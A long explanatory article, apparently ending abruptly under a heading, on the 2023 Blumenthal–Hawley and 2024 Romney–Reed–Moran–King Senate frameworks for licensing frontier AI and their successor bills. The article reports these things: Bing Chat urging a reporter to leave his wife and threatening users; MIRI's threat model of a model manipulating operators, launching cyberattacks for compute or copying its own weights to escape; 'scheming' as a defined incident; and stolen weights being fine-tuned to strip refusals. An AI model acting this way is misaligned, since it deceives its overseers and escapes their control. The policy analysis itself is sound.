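# Two Bipartisan Senate Frameworks for Licensing and Securing Frontier AI, 2023 to 2024

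## Background: frontier models, model weights and how a Senate proposal becomes law

Two bipartisan groups of US senators published outlines for federal laws that would require developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to get a government license. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, released the first in September 2023. Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, released the second in April 2024 with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent. Neither proposal became law.

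Each document was a framework, a short public outline of a future law, and had no bill number or legal force. The Blumenthal–Hawley text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), has five paragraphs, on topics from licensing to deepfakes and children's safety. The Romney group's text, which AGORA reproduces as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Both groups also wanted to control who could obtain an advanced model, and understanding that part of the proposals requires knowing what a model physically is.

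### Model weights

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model's outputs fit the training data. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs in response to inputs. Developing one model usually produces several sets of weights. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, distinguishes among the weights produced by initial training, the checkpoints that developers save during training, and the weights of fine-tuned versions, which have had further training for some purpose. A developer that wants to keep a model to itself has to protect all of them.

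A thief can rarely use a stolen trade secret straight away. Someone who steals a chemical process, for example, still has to build the plant. The same is true of most AI know-how. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's weights from the techniques used to make it, which are found in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. A rival who learns one of these techniques still needs chips and data to train a model with it, while a rival who copies the weights already has the trained model.

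Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. The research organization RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that rate, a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would cost less than $5.

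Theft also removes most of the protection against misuse. Some safeguards run on the developer's servers, where software checks for dangerous requests and staff can close an account. These safeguards do not apply to a copy on someone else's machines. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. RAND therefore judged that a thief could readily abuse a model "without restrictions or monitoring." The developer cannot recall or patch the stolen copy.

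A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so RAND expects unauthorized copying to be easier to notice than the theft of an idea that an engineer can memorize. But once anyone can download the weights, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies, whether a thief, a careless recipient or the developer itself put them online.

In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. On June 6, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley demanded an explanation in a letter that Senator Hawley's office (2023) published. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on July 25, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned that bad actors could steal a model from a company's servers and asked for stringent, mandatory security standards for frontier developers (*Written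 Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023).

### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

Any law on frontier models has to define which models it covers. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Romney group set its threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale. Training takes roughly

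C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. For every token, each weight accounts for about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the weight. A model with a trillion weights therefore reaches 10^26 after some 17 trillion tokens. The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, comes out at about 5 × 10^23, around half of one percent of the threshold. The leak that alarmed Blumenthal and Hawley involved a model far too small for the later rule to notice.

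Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until training is at least partly complete. But compute is only a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Amodei told the subcommittee that the power of an AI system depends roughly on the product of the number of chips, their speed, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. A count of operations leaves out the algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have been equivalent to about a threefold gain in compute each year, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year.

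Over time, a fixed threshold will therefore include some models it shouldn't and may miss others it should cover. As budgets grow, it catches more models, including some no longer near the frontier. As algorithms improve, a developer can match last year's model with about a third of the operations, so an equally capable new model may fall below the threshold. The Romney group proposed that the figure be reevaluated regularly. The problem had not yet arisen in April 2024, when *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, described the models in question as "still yet to be developed."

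### Executive Order 14110

The Romney group took its threshold from the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, five and a half months before the group's framework came out. Blumenthal and Hawley had released theirs about seven weeks before the order, when there was no official threshold to use, and gave GPT-4 as an example of what they meant.

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power. The order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models." Its definition covers broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters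 that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until the Secretary set technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The White House order required these companies to keep the government informed of their current and planned training activities and of how they secured the training process against sophisticated threats. They had to report who owned and possessed their models' weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior.

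The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, linked by sufficiently fast networking, to report its location and computing power. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The order further required the Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who used their machines for large training runs.

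None of this required developers to hold a license. The reporting provisions set no minimum standard for protecting weights, so a company could comply by truthfully describing poor security. They also did not let the Commerce Department stop a domestic developer from training or releasing a model. Both Senate frameworks went further on that last point, because a developer would need a license before it acted.

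The order was also easy to undo. President Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Trump's own order on frontier models, issued in June 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation from the companies, and a clause quoted in NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) disclaims any mandatory licensing. A statute is much harder to enact than an executive order, but a president cannot repeal one by executive order.

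### From framework to law

Before Congress can vote on a framework, someone has to turn it into a bill with definitions, deadlines, penalties and a named agency in charge. The Romney group did so in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), numbered S. 5616. The framework had listed four options for the oversight entity, the body that would issue licenses. The drafters had to pick one, and the first substantive section of the ten-section bill creates an office in the Department of Commerce. They kept the 10^26 threshold and adopted the executive order's figure for large computing clusters.

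Once a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full Senate (to "report" it). The chair largely controls whether any of this happens, and most bills do not get past committee.

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely, and it ordinarily takes 60 of the 100 senators to end it. Neither party held 60 seats at any time from 2023 to 2026, so a contested AI bill could not pass without votes from both parties. This is largely why the frameworks' bipartisan support mattered. The House of Representatives must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

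All of this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. Every unfinished bill lapses when that Congress ends, and a sponsor who wants to try again must introduce a new bill, which gets a new number and starts again in committee. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. The Romney group had introduced S. 5616 only fifteen days earlier, and the legislative tracker Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) shows no action after the bill was referred to committee that day. A different AI bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), also lapsed, even though the Commerce Committee had reported it to the full Senate on December 18.

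Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review*, 2023). These positions let them call witnesses and question the heads of AI companies in public. But S. 5616 went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which neither senator chaired. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It went to the same committee, which would decide whether it advanced.

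The main dates up to the end of the 118th Congress were these:

- June 6, 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley write to Meta about the LLaMA leak.
- June 7, 2023: Hawley publishes principles for AI legislation. A license for developers of generative AI is already among them, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*.
- July 25, 2023: The Judiciary subcommittee hears Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the witnesses named in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023).
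- September 8, 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley announce their framework. This is the date that the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2023) gives; AGORA has September 7.
- September 12, 2023: At another hearing, Blumenthal calls the framework a "blueprint" and hopes to have legislation by the end of the year, as Senator Blumenthal's office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* reports.
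- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- April 16, 2024: Romney, Reed, Moran and King send their framework to the leaders of the Senate's informal AI working group. Senator Reed's office invites comments until May 17.
- December 19, 2024: The same four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduce S. 5616, which they built on the framework, according to Senator Hassan's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

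## Blumenthal and Hawley: license AI developers and make them liable

Blumenthal and Hawley based their case on what had happened with social media. At the hearing on September 12, 2023, four days after they announced the framework, Hawley argued that Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world," which then ran experiments on American children. He called the result "nearly an unmitigated disaster," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record. Blumenthal expected AI to be even harder to contain once it had spread, and both senators wanted binding rules before then.

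Some of their colleagues thought existing law was enough. Blumenthal replied that nobody treats airline and drug safety laws as a reason to do without rules for cars or medical devices. The two senators also did not want to rely on the voluntary safety commitments from AI companies that the White House had announced in July. Eight more companies joined those commitments on the day of the hearing. Blumenthal called the framework a blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections" when his office announced it.

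An exchange about children illustrates the argument for regulating AI before it causes harm. Microsoft let users as young as 13 talk to its chatbot, Bing Chat, which in February 2023 had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Hawley asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to raise the age limit. Smith would not commit to that and said Microsoft had fixed the fault by the next day. Hawley worried that children would encounter such faults before the company fixed them, and told Smith, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig." Smith answered that he was not asking for trust and that a licensing obligation existed for this purpose, but Hawley pointed out that there was no such obligation yet.

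The comparison with social media is a good argument for acting early, but a weaker one for licensing. Lawsuits, privacy law or a higher age limit could have addressed many of Hawley's complaints without requiring a license to launch a website. A license makes more sense where a single release could do damage that no later lawsuit or software update would undo. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote one framework for all of these harms, so a single page covers facial recognition, deepfakes and exports to China.

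### The five parts of the framework

The first part, in the copy that AGORA holds, would require two groups of companies to register with an independent oversight body. One group develops "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4. The other develops models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The second group would have to register regardless of size, so a small company that built a facial recognition model with a tiny fraction of the computing power GPT-4 needed would register with the same body as OpenAI.

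To hold a license, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain four programs:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance, which usually means controlling where training data comes from and how the company handles it
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider giving state attorneys general the power to enforce the same rules. Blumenthal and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and Blumenthal told the hearing that they had "a deep and abiding affection" for the powers of that office. State enforcement would also provide a backup if the federal body lacked staff or political support.

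The body's employees would face strong conflict-of-interest rules. The senators wanted to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the "revolving door", in which officials move between the regulator and the industry. This is particularly difficult in AI because many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for companies that build them. The body would also monitor AI's effects on the economy, including employment. Blumenthal told the hearing that his nightmare was massive unemployment, though he acknowledged that the framework did not deal with it directly.

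The licensing proposal leaves most of the hard decisions to whoever would draft the bill. It has no compute threshold, so a developer could not calculate whether its model was "sophisticated" enough to be covered. It does not name an agency to administer the licenses or set a penalty for operating without one. It is also unclear whether a company would need a license to train a model, to release it, or to be in the business at all.

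The most important omission is a ground for refusing a license. A company could maintain all four programs and still find, in its own tests, that a new model gives useful help with building a weapon. The framework does not say whether the oversight body could then withhold the license. If it could not, the company could sell the model under a license that certified only that it had the right procedures.

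The second part concerns liability. The oversight body could act against companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognized harms. Victims could also sue under a private right of action. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields online services from liability for what their users post, but it was unclear whether it also protected companies from liability for what their chatbots wrote. The framework would clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Congress would also directly prohibit some harms that were already appearing, including sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

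Liability complements licensing because a court can examine harm that has already occurred, whereas a regulator has to anticipate it. But the framework does not specify how the two would interact. A company that had passed an audit might argue in court that it had therefore taken reasonable care, and the framework has no provision on that defense.

The third part, on national security, would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. It does not address theft.

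The fourth part, on transparency, would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies that build products on it. Independent researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate models. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database that included significant incidents.

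The fifth part protects consumers and children. Companies that use AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected, who could request a human review. The framework calls these measures "safety brakes," but Smith used nearly the same term at the hearing for an emergency stop on AI that controls an electrical grid or water supply. Consumers would also gain control over how AI systems use their personal data. The framework would impose "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but does not specify them.

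### The September 2023 hearing

Three witnesses testified about the framework before Blumenthal and Hawley's Judiciary subcommittee: Smith; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

Smith was the strongest supporter of licensing. He called it "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios, though not sufficient for every problem, and compared it to a driver's license. He did not want one agency to handle everything. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs and would need the expertise to assess AI in that work. Microsoft would have needed a license under this plan, but could have afforded one more easily than most competitors. Smith acknowledged the danger of making a license so hard to get that only a few big companies could have one.

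Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, raised questions the text had left open. He said Congress would have to define what it was regulating, and asked whether the law would cover whichever models were the most powerful at a given moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith said people in industry, government and universities were still working on this. He said a model like GPT-4 is relatively easy to regulate because it is expensive and only a handful exist. But an academic might build a cheap open-source model that did only four things well, which a rule aimed at the biggest models would miss, and somebody might use it to create the next pandemic virus.

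Ossoff also asked what the license would permit, and Smith said mostly deployment. He compared the license to civil aviation certification, in which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new Boeing plane as safe before an airline can fly it. The developer of a future "GPT-12" would likewise need a license before releasing it. Training would not require a license, though a developer might have to tell an oversight body when a training run began and ended. The framework gives no ground for refusing a license, but under Smith's version the agency could refuse by declining to certify a model as safe.

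Dally doubted that the government could regulate the creation of models at all. Even a very large model fits on a big USB drive, he said, and developers who could not train one in the United States would train it somewhere else. He also worried about barriers for academics and entrepreneurs. But he accepted stricter licensing for high-risk uses, because he wanted the strictness of rules to depend on the consequences of an error. A model that chooses a medical procedure can injure a patient, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste some power.

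This works well for a model with one job but less well for a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot list everything that customers will do with it. *Oversight of AI* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes Dally himself warning in his testimony that frontier models may have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities." If so, somebody has to test the model itself before anyone can sort its uses into safe and dangerous ones.

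Hartzog thought that much of what lawmakers were considering did not go far enough. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures," necessary but too easy for companies to turn into box-checking. He wanted duties of loyalty and care toward the people whose data companies use, liability for defective design, and bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public places. Hartzog praised the framework for combining several tools, but his argument conflicts with one of its examples of what to license, facial recognition. A license would officially permit a technology he considered fundamentally dangerous and thought should not exist.

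John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, doubted that the Senate was ready to legislate on AI. He said most senators knew little about it beyond a general impression of its promise and danger, and could not yet write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose." He preferred small steps, starting with a bill requiring that consumers be told when a machine had produced what they were seeing, and who owned the machine.

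The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, was more sympathetic. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. In its response to the framework, CSET argued that before licensing developers, the government would have to define the key elements of safety, responsibility and harm that it wanted them to address. For example, companies cannot report adverse incidents consistently under the framework's fourth program until someone defines what counts as an incident.

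CSET offered a starting point in its work with the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Past cases can help an agency decide what to count and how to classify it, but they are less useful for a danger that has never occurred, such as a model that enables a biological attack. CSET was also exploring market incentives and tort liability, the law under which injured people sue for damages, as ways to make companies put human well-being ahead of profit.

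### From a license to a testing program

Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but the subcommittee was still gathering testimony in September 2024, when it held its sixth AI hearing of that Congress (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). On September 29, 2025, two years after the framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which does not require AI developers to be licensed.

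The bill would instead give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced AI. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed for its tests, including code, training data and model weights. Government testers would try to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those real attackers were likely to use. Some of this work would be classified. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

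Under the bill, a developer that does not take part or refuses to hand over the material cannot deploy its model, and publishing an open-source model counts as deployment. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, or at least $365 million over a year, which is well above the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. Developers must participate even before they deploy anything, because the bill defines a developer to include someone who takes steps to start a training run.

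The bill has no approval step and sets no standard that a model must pass, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) and the magazine Reason (2025) both described it as a system of government approval. A developer complies by participating and supplying information. If the tests showed that a model could help an adversary attack a power grid, the department would include that in its report, but the bill gives it no power to keep the model off the market. Because the bill does not define participation, the department might try to gain some control by treating a developer as a participant only once testing had finished, but this would only allow it to delay a release, not refuse one.

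S. 2938 resolves several things that the framework had left open. Hawley and Blumenthal chose an agency, a threshold and a penalty, and like Smith, they made deployment the point of control. They also defined an "adverse AI incident," as CSET had asked for this kind of definition. The term includes a loss of control over an AI system, a risk that an adversary will weaponize it, a threat to critical infrastructure, and "scheming," in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition or labor markets.

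The threshold made the law much narrower by excluding models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition unless they were enormous. GPT-4, the framework's own example, would not be covered either, since no model had reached the threshold a year after GPT-4's release. The threshold would also be hard to change, because a new definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

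S. 2938 omits most of the framework's other parts. It has no private right of action, no role for state attorneys general and no conflict-of-interest rules for the testers. Hawley pursued liability in a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Reason reports he introduced the same week. He and Blumenthal addressed their concern for children in the GUARD Act, a bill on minors and chatbots. That bill advanced further than S. 2938, clearing the Judiciary Committee unanimously in spring 2026, though PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) reported that the Senate had not scheduled a floor vote.

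The bill keeps licensing only as a subject for study. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The Secretary would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalization, if it seemed likely to arise.

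Here the senators concede a good deal to Kennedy. In 2023 they proposed licensing developers without deciding what would disqualify one. By 2025 they wanted the government to collect evidence first, so that Congress could decide, in the bill's words, "on the basis of empirical testing." The politics had also changed. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasts the bill with the Trump administration's July 2025 plan, which favored removing barriers to AI development. It would probably have been harder to win support for a license by then, though Hawley presented the bill as a way to leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks."

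By the senators' own earlier reasoning, the delay is risky. If the department took its full 360 days and Congress then spent another year or two on a licensing law, companies could release several generations of models before any had to meet a safety standard. Hawley and Blumenthal did keep participation mandatory, so companies could not choose which models to submit or what to withhold. In September 2026, while pressing for a vote, they told congressional leaders in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

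In December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, revived the stronger version by introducing the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the act as a full licensing regime, in which the government must approve an advanced model before its developer can release it.

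## Romney, Reed, Moran and King: license only frontier models, against four extreme risks

The Romney group proposed a much narrower law than Blumenthal and Hawley had. It left deepfakes, facial recognition and children's use of chatbots to other legislation. Only a few future models would need a license, and the government would check only whether they had enough safeguards to keep them from helping someone create a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear threat.

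Romney became interested in regulating AI because of this danger. In September 2023 he was the senior Republican on a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, which Hassan chaired. He said at a subcommittee hearing that month that he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful about it, according to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*. He had heard in a briefing that about 100 scientists could recreate the smallpox virus, and that AI would enable a million people to do it.

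### The case for a narrow license

Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, told the hearing that most government agencies could deal with AI in their own fields, as the Department of Transportation could by regulating self-driving cars. But if someone were building an AI that would predictably kill millions of people, "there is no part of government that has clear responsibility" for dealing with it. The Romney group designed its framework to fill this gap, so it did not need to cover uses like self-driving cars.

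Gregory Allen, who directs an AI policy research center, pointed out that existing American weapons controls restrict access to a list of known pathogens, such as anthrax. AI could help somebody design one that isn't on the list. Checking the model itself could catch this risk before anyone made the pathogen. Allen also warned against banning useful work, since companies that synthesize DNA will need AI to recognize pathogens nobody has seen before.

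The senators wanted to act before such models existed. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), Romney complained that no American regulation yet restricted uses of AI that could have catastrophic results. The article quotes Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, who argued that rules made after the first concrete harm would almost certainly come too late. AI models improve and spread faster than Congress legislates, and a lawsuit filed after a biological attack could not undo it.

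A narrow law would also place little burden on the rest of the industry. The Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024) published the framework with a letter in which the four senators insisted that American companies keep their lead over foreign adversaries and that new rules "not bar new entrants." A start-up whose models stayed below the compute threshold would need no license, and neither would a company that used AI to read X-rays. AdvaMed, a trade association that represents medical imaging manufacturers, backed the framework in a letter to the senators, *Proposed Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (2024), and urged them to keep the distinction between frontier models and the AI already in medical devices. The letter is weak evidence that licensing would work, because the rule would exempt AdvaMed's members, but it does show how a narrow scope can turn likely opponents into supporters.

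In their letter, the senators also mention disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, and describe their proposal as "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on those subjects.

### Hardware, development and deployment

A model must meet two conditions to count as a frontier model under the framework. In AGORA's copy, it must be "trained on an enormous amount of computing power – greater than 10^26 operations." It must also be either "broadly-capable, general purpose, and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks" or "intended to be used for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity, or nuclear development."

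The first condition would exempt a specialized biology model trained with 10^24 operations, however dangerous it was. The Romney group left out the executive order's lower threshold for biological models, which is strange for a proposal so concerned with biological weapons.

The rules would begin with hardware. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report large purchases or large-scale use to the oversight entity. They would also have to identify and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. Romney had told reporters that tracking powerful chips, and keeping them from certain countries, was the only idea he had heard that might limit the threat. The oversight entity could also use the reports to check on developers, for example by asking questions when a cloud company reported a huge training run that no developer had reported.

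Before training a frontier model, a company would have to notify the oversight entity, which would have no power to stop the training. During development, the company would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards. The senators were less sure about follow-up reports, writing that developers "could be required" to explain what they had done.

Before releasing a model, the developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a license. The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so officials could not withhold a license because a model was biased or likely to eliminate jobs. Unlike Blumenthal and Hawley, the Romney group gave a clear ground for refusing a license, although it left the rule writers to define "sufficient."

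The license would come in tiers. A low-risk model could get a license for open-weight release, which the framework calls open-source deployment. A riskier one might get a license only for vetted customers or limited public use. A model could be safe enough to offer through a monitored service but too dangerous to release openly, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

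The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In comments to Romney's office on May 17, 2024, it argued that regulators should therefore assess a model as though it had no safety fine-tuning if the developer intends to publish the weights. Under that rule, very few models with dangerous knowledge would qualify for the open tier.

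### Four candidates for the oversight entity

The senators offered Congress four choices of oversight entity:

- **An interagency body**, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for threats to national security. Experts on pathogens, nuclear material and hacking work in different departments, and this body would bring them together.
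- **The Department of Commerce**, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security. NIST develops technical standards, while the bureau administers export controls.
- **The Department of Energy**, which oversees the national laboratories. It has some of the government's most powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets.
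- **A new agency**, on the ground that frontier models pose risks that don't fit any existing agency's jurisdiction.

Whichever they chose, the senators wanted the entity to employ both weapons specialists, perhaps on loan from other agencies, and AI scientists and engineers.

Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, criticized two of these options in PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*. He said Commerce and NIST are not set up as oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress. He is right about NIST, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security already decides whether companies may export sensitive technology. Any of the four options would have needed a statute anyway, and the framework outlined one.

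Reese called a new agency an "extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence services. But under the framework the developer needs the license, so the Pentagon could use a licensed model without applying for its own license, though it might have to wait longer for new models. Reese preferred the office in the Department of Homeland Security that works on weapons of mass destruction. That office would know about the weapons but would still have to hire people who understand the models.

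### MIRI's objection: the framework covers misuse but not loss of control

All four risks involve someone deliberately using a model to do harm. MIRI called the framework an "excellent first step" but objected that a powerful model could also cause a catastrophe when its user meant well. Developers do not understand their models' inner workings well enough to predict how the models will behave in new situations. MIRI pointed to Bing Chat, which had threatened users in 2023 although Microsoft never intended it to. A more capable and independent system could do much greater damage. It might launch a cyberattack to get more computing power, manipulate its operators, or copy its own weights to a less secure computer.

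A terrorist usually has to wait until a developer releases a model, or else steal it, but a model that acts on its own could cause harm during training or internal testing. A license before release would come too late to prevent that harm. MIRI therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous autonomy throughout development, and wanted cybersecurity standards that would prevent models from escaping as well as being stolen. It also wanted outside audits, since AI companies should not be "grading their own homework."

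MIRI had a separate complaint about the threshold. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* months it takes roughly

10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

operations. After two years that is an eighth of the original figure. By December 2026, 32 months after the framework, it would be a sixteenth, or about 6 × 10^24. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly, and eventually to replace it with a test of what models can do.

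The senators could have answered MIRI on loss of control in several ways. They had said that their framework would not exclude other proposals, and it would require the oversight entity to study new risks and report them to Congress. They could also have argued that a regulator might struggle to defend refusing licenses on the basis of tests for autonomy. MIRI itself acknowledged that these tests are much harder than tests for misuse, because testers must find the full range of what a model can do, and that the methods still need significant research. Some of the safeguards also overlap, since MIRI expected security against thieves to help, at least at first, against a model that tried to escape by copying itself.

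These answers justify caution about refusing licenses, but not leaving the tests out. A developer could run imperfect tests during training and report the results without the government basing a license on them. Hawley and Blumenthal took roughly this approach in S. 2938, whose testing program covers loss of control. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI praises the bill for this but regrets that developers would not have to disclose anything before training or internal use. Such disclosure was half of what MIRI had asked Romney for.

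### S. 5616: who would have to do what

S. 5616, the December 2024 bill, combines two of the framework's options for an oversight entity. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The President would appoint its head, an Under Secretary with national security experience, subject to Senate confirmation. The office would work with eight agencies named in the bill, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, and each would have to lend it at least one employee for at least a year.

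The office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on recruitment and pay, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. The bill authorizes $50 million, less than the reported cost of training GPT-4. Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

The senators added radiological threats to the original four risks and made a model's coverage depend on whether it "is accessible to users in the United States." This test would cover a foreign company that offered a frontier model to Americans. Read literally, though, the test makes little sense for a review before release, when the public cannot yet use the model. A court would probably apply it to models that a developer intends to offer in the United States.

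The definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, which is broader than the case for a narrow law suggests. A medical software company that adapted a frontier model to summarize patient records could have to follow the same standards as the company that built the model, and evaluate its own version before selling it. AdvaMed had asked the senators not to apply the rules for frontier models to the medical device industry, but this definition could have subjected some AdvaMed members to them.

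Owners of the largest data centers would report their names and locations. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to follow know-your-customer rules, but only when dealing with foreign persons. The sellers would collect the customer's name, where it would use the product, and who its real owners were. The weakness is that the bill treats any company organized under American law as a US person. A foreign firm could buy through a Delaware subsidiary, and these rules would not require the seller to ask who owned it.

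The duty to notify the government before training disappeared. Developers would instead follow federal standards for red-teaming and other ways of reducing the listed risks during development, including when they select and process training data. They would also follow cybersecurity standards for protecting weights, and report on how they had carried out both sets of standards.

The bill also does little about MIRI's complaint that the threshold would go out of date. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, but only Congress could adopt them.

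### The take-home test and the baseline

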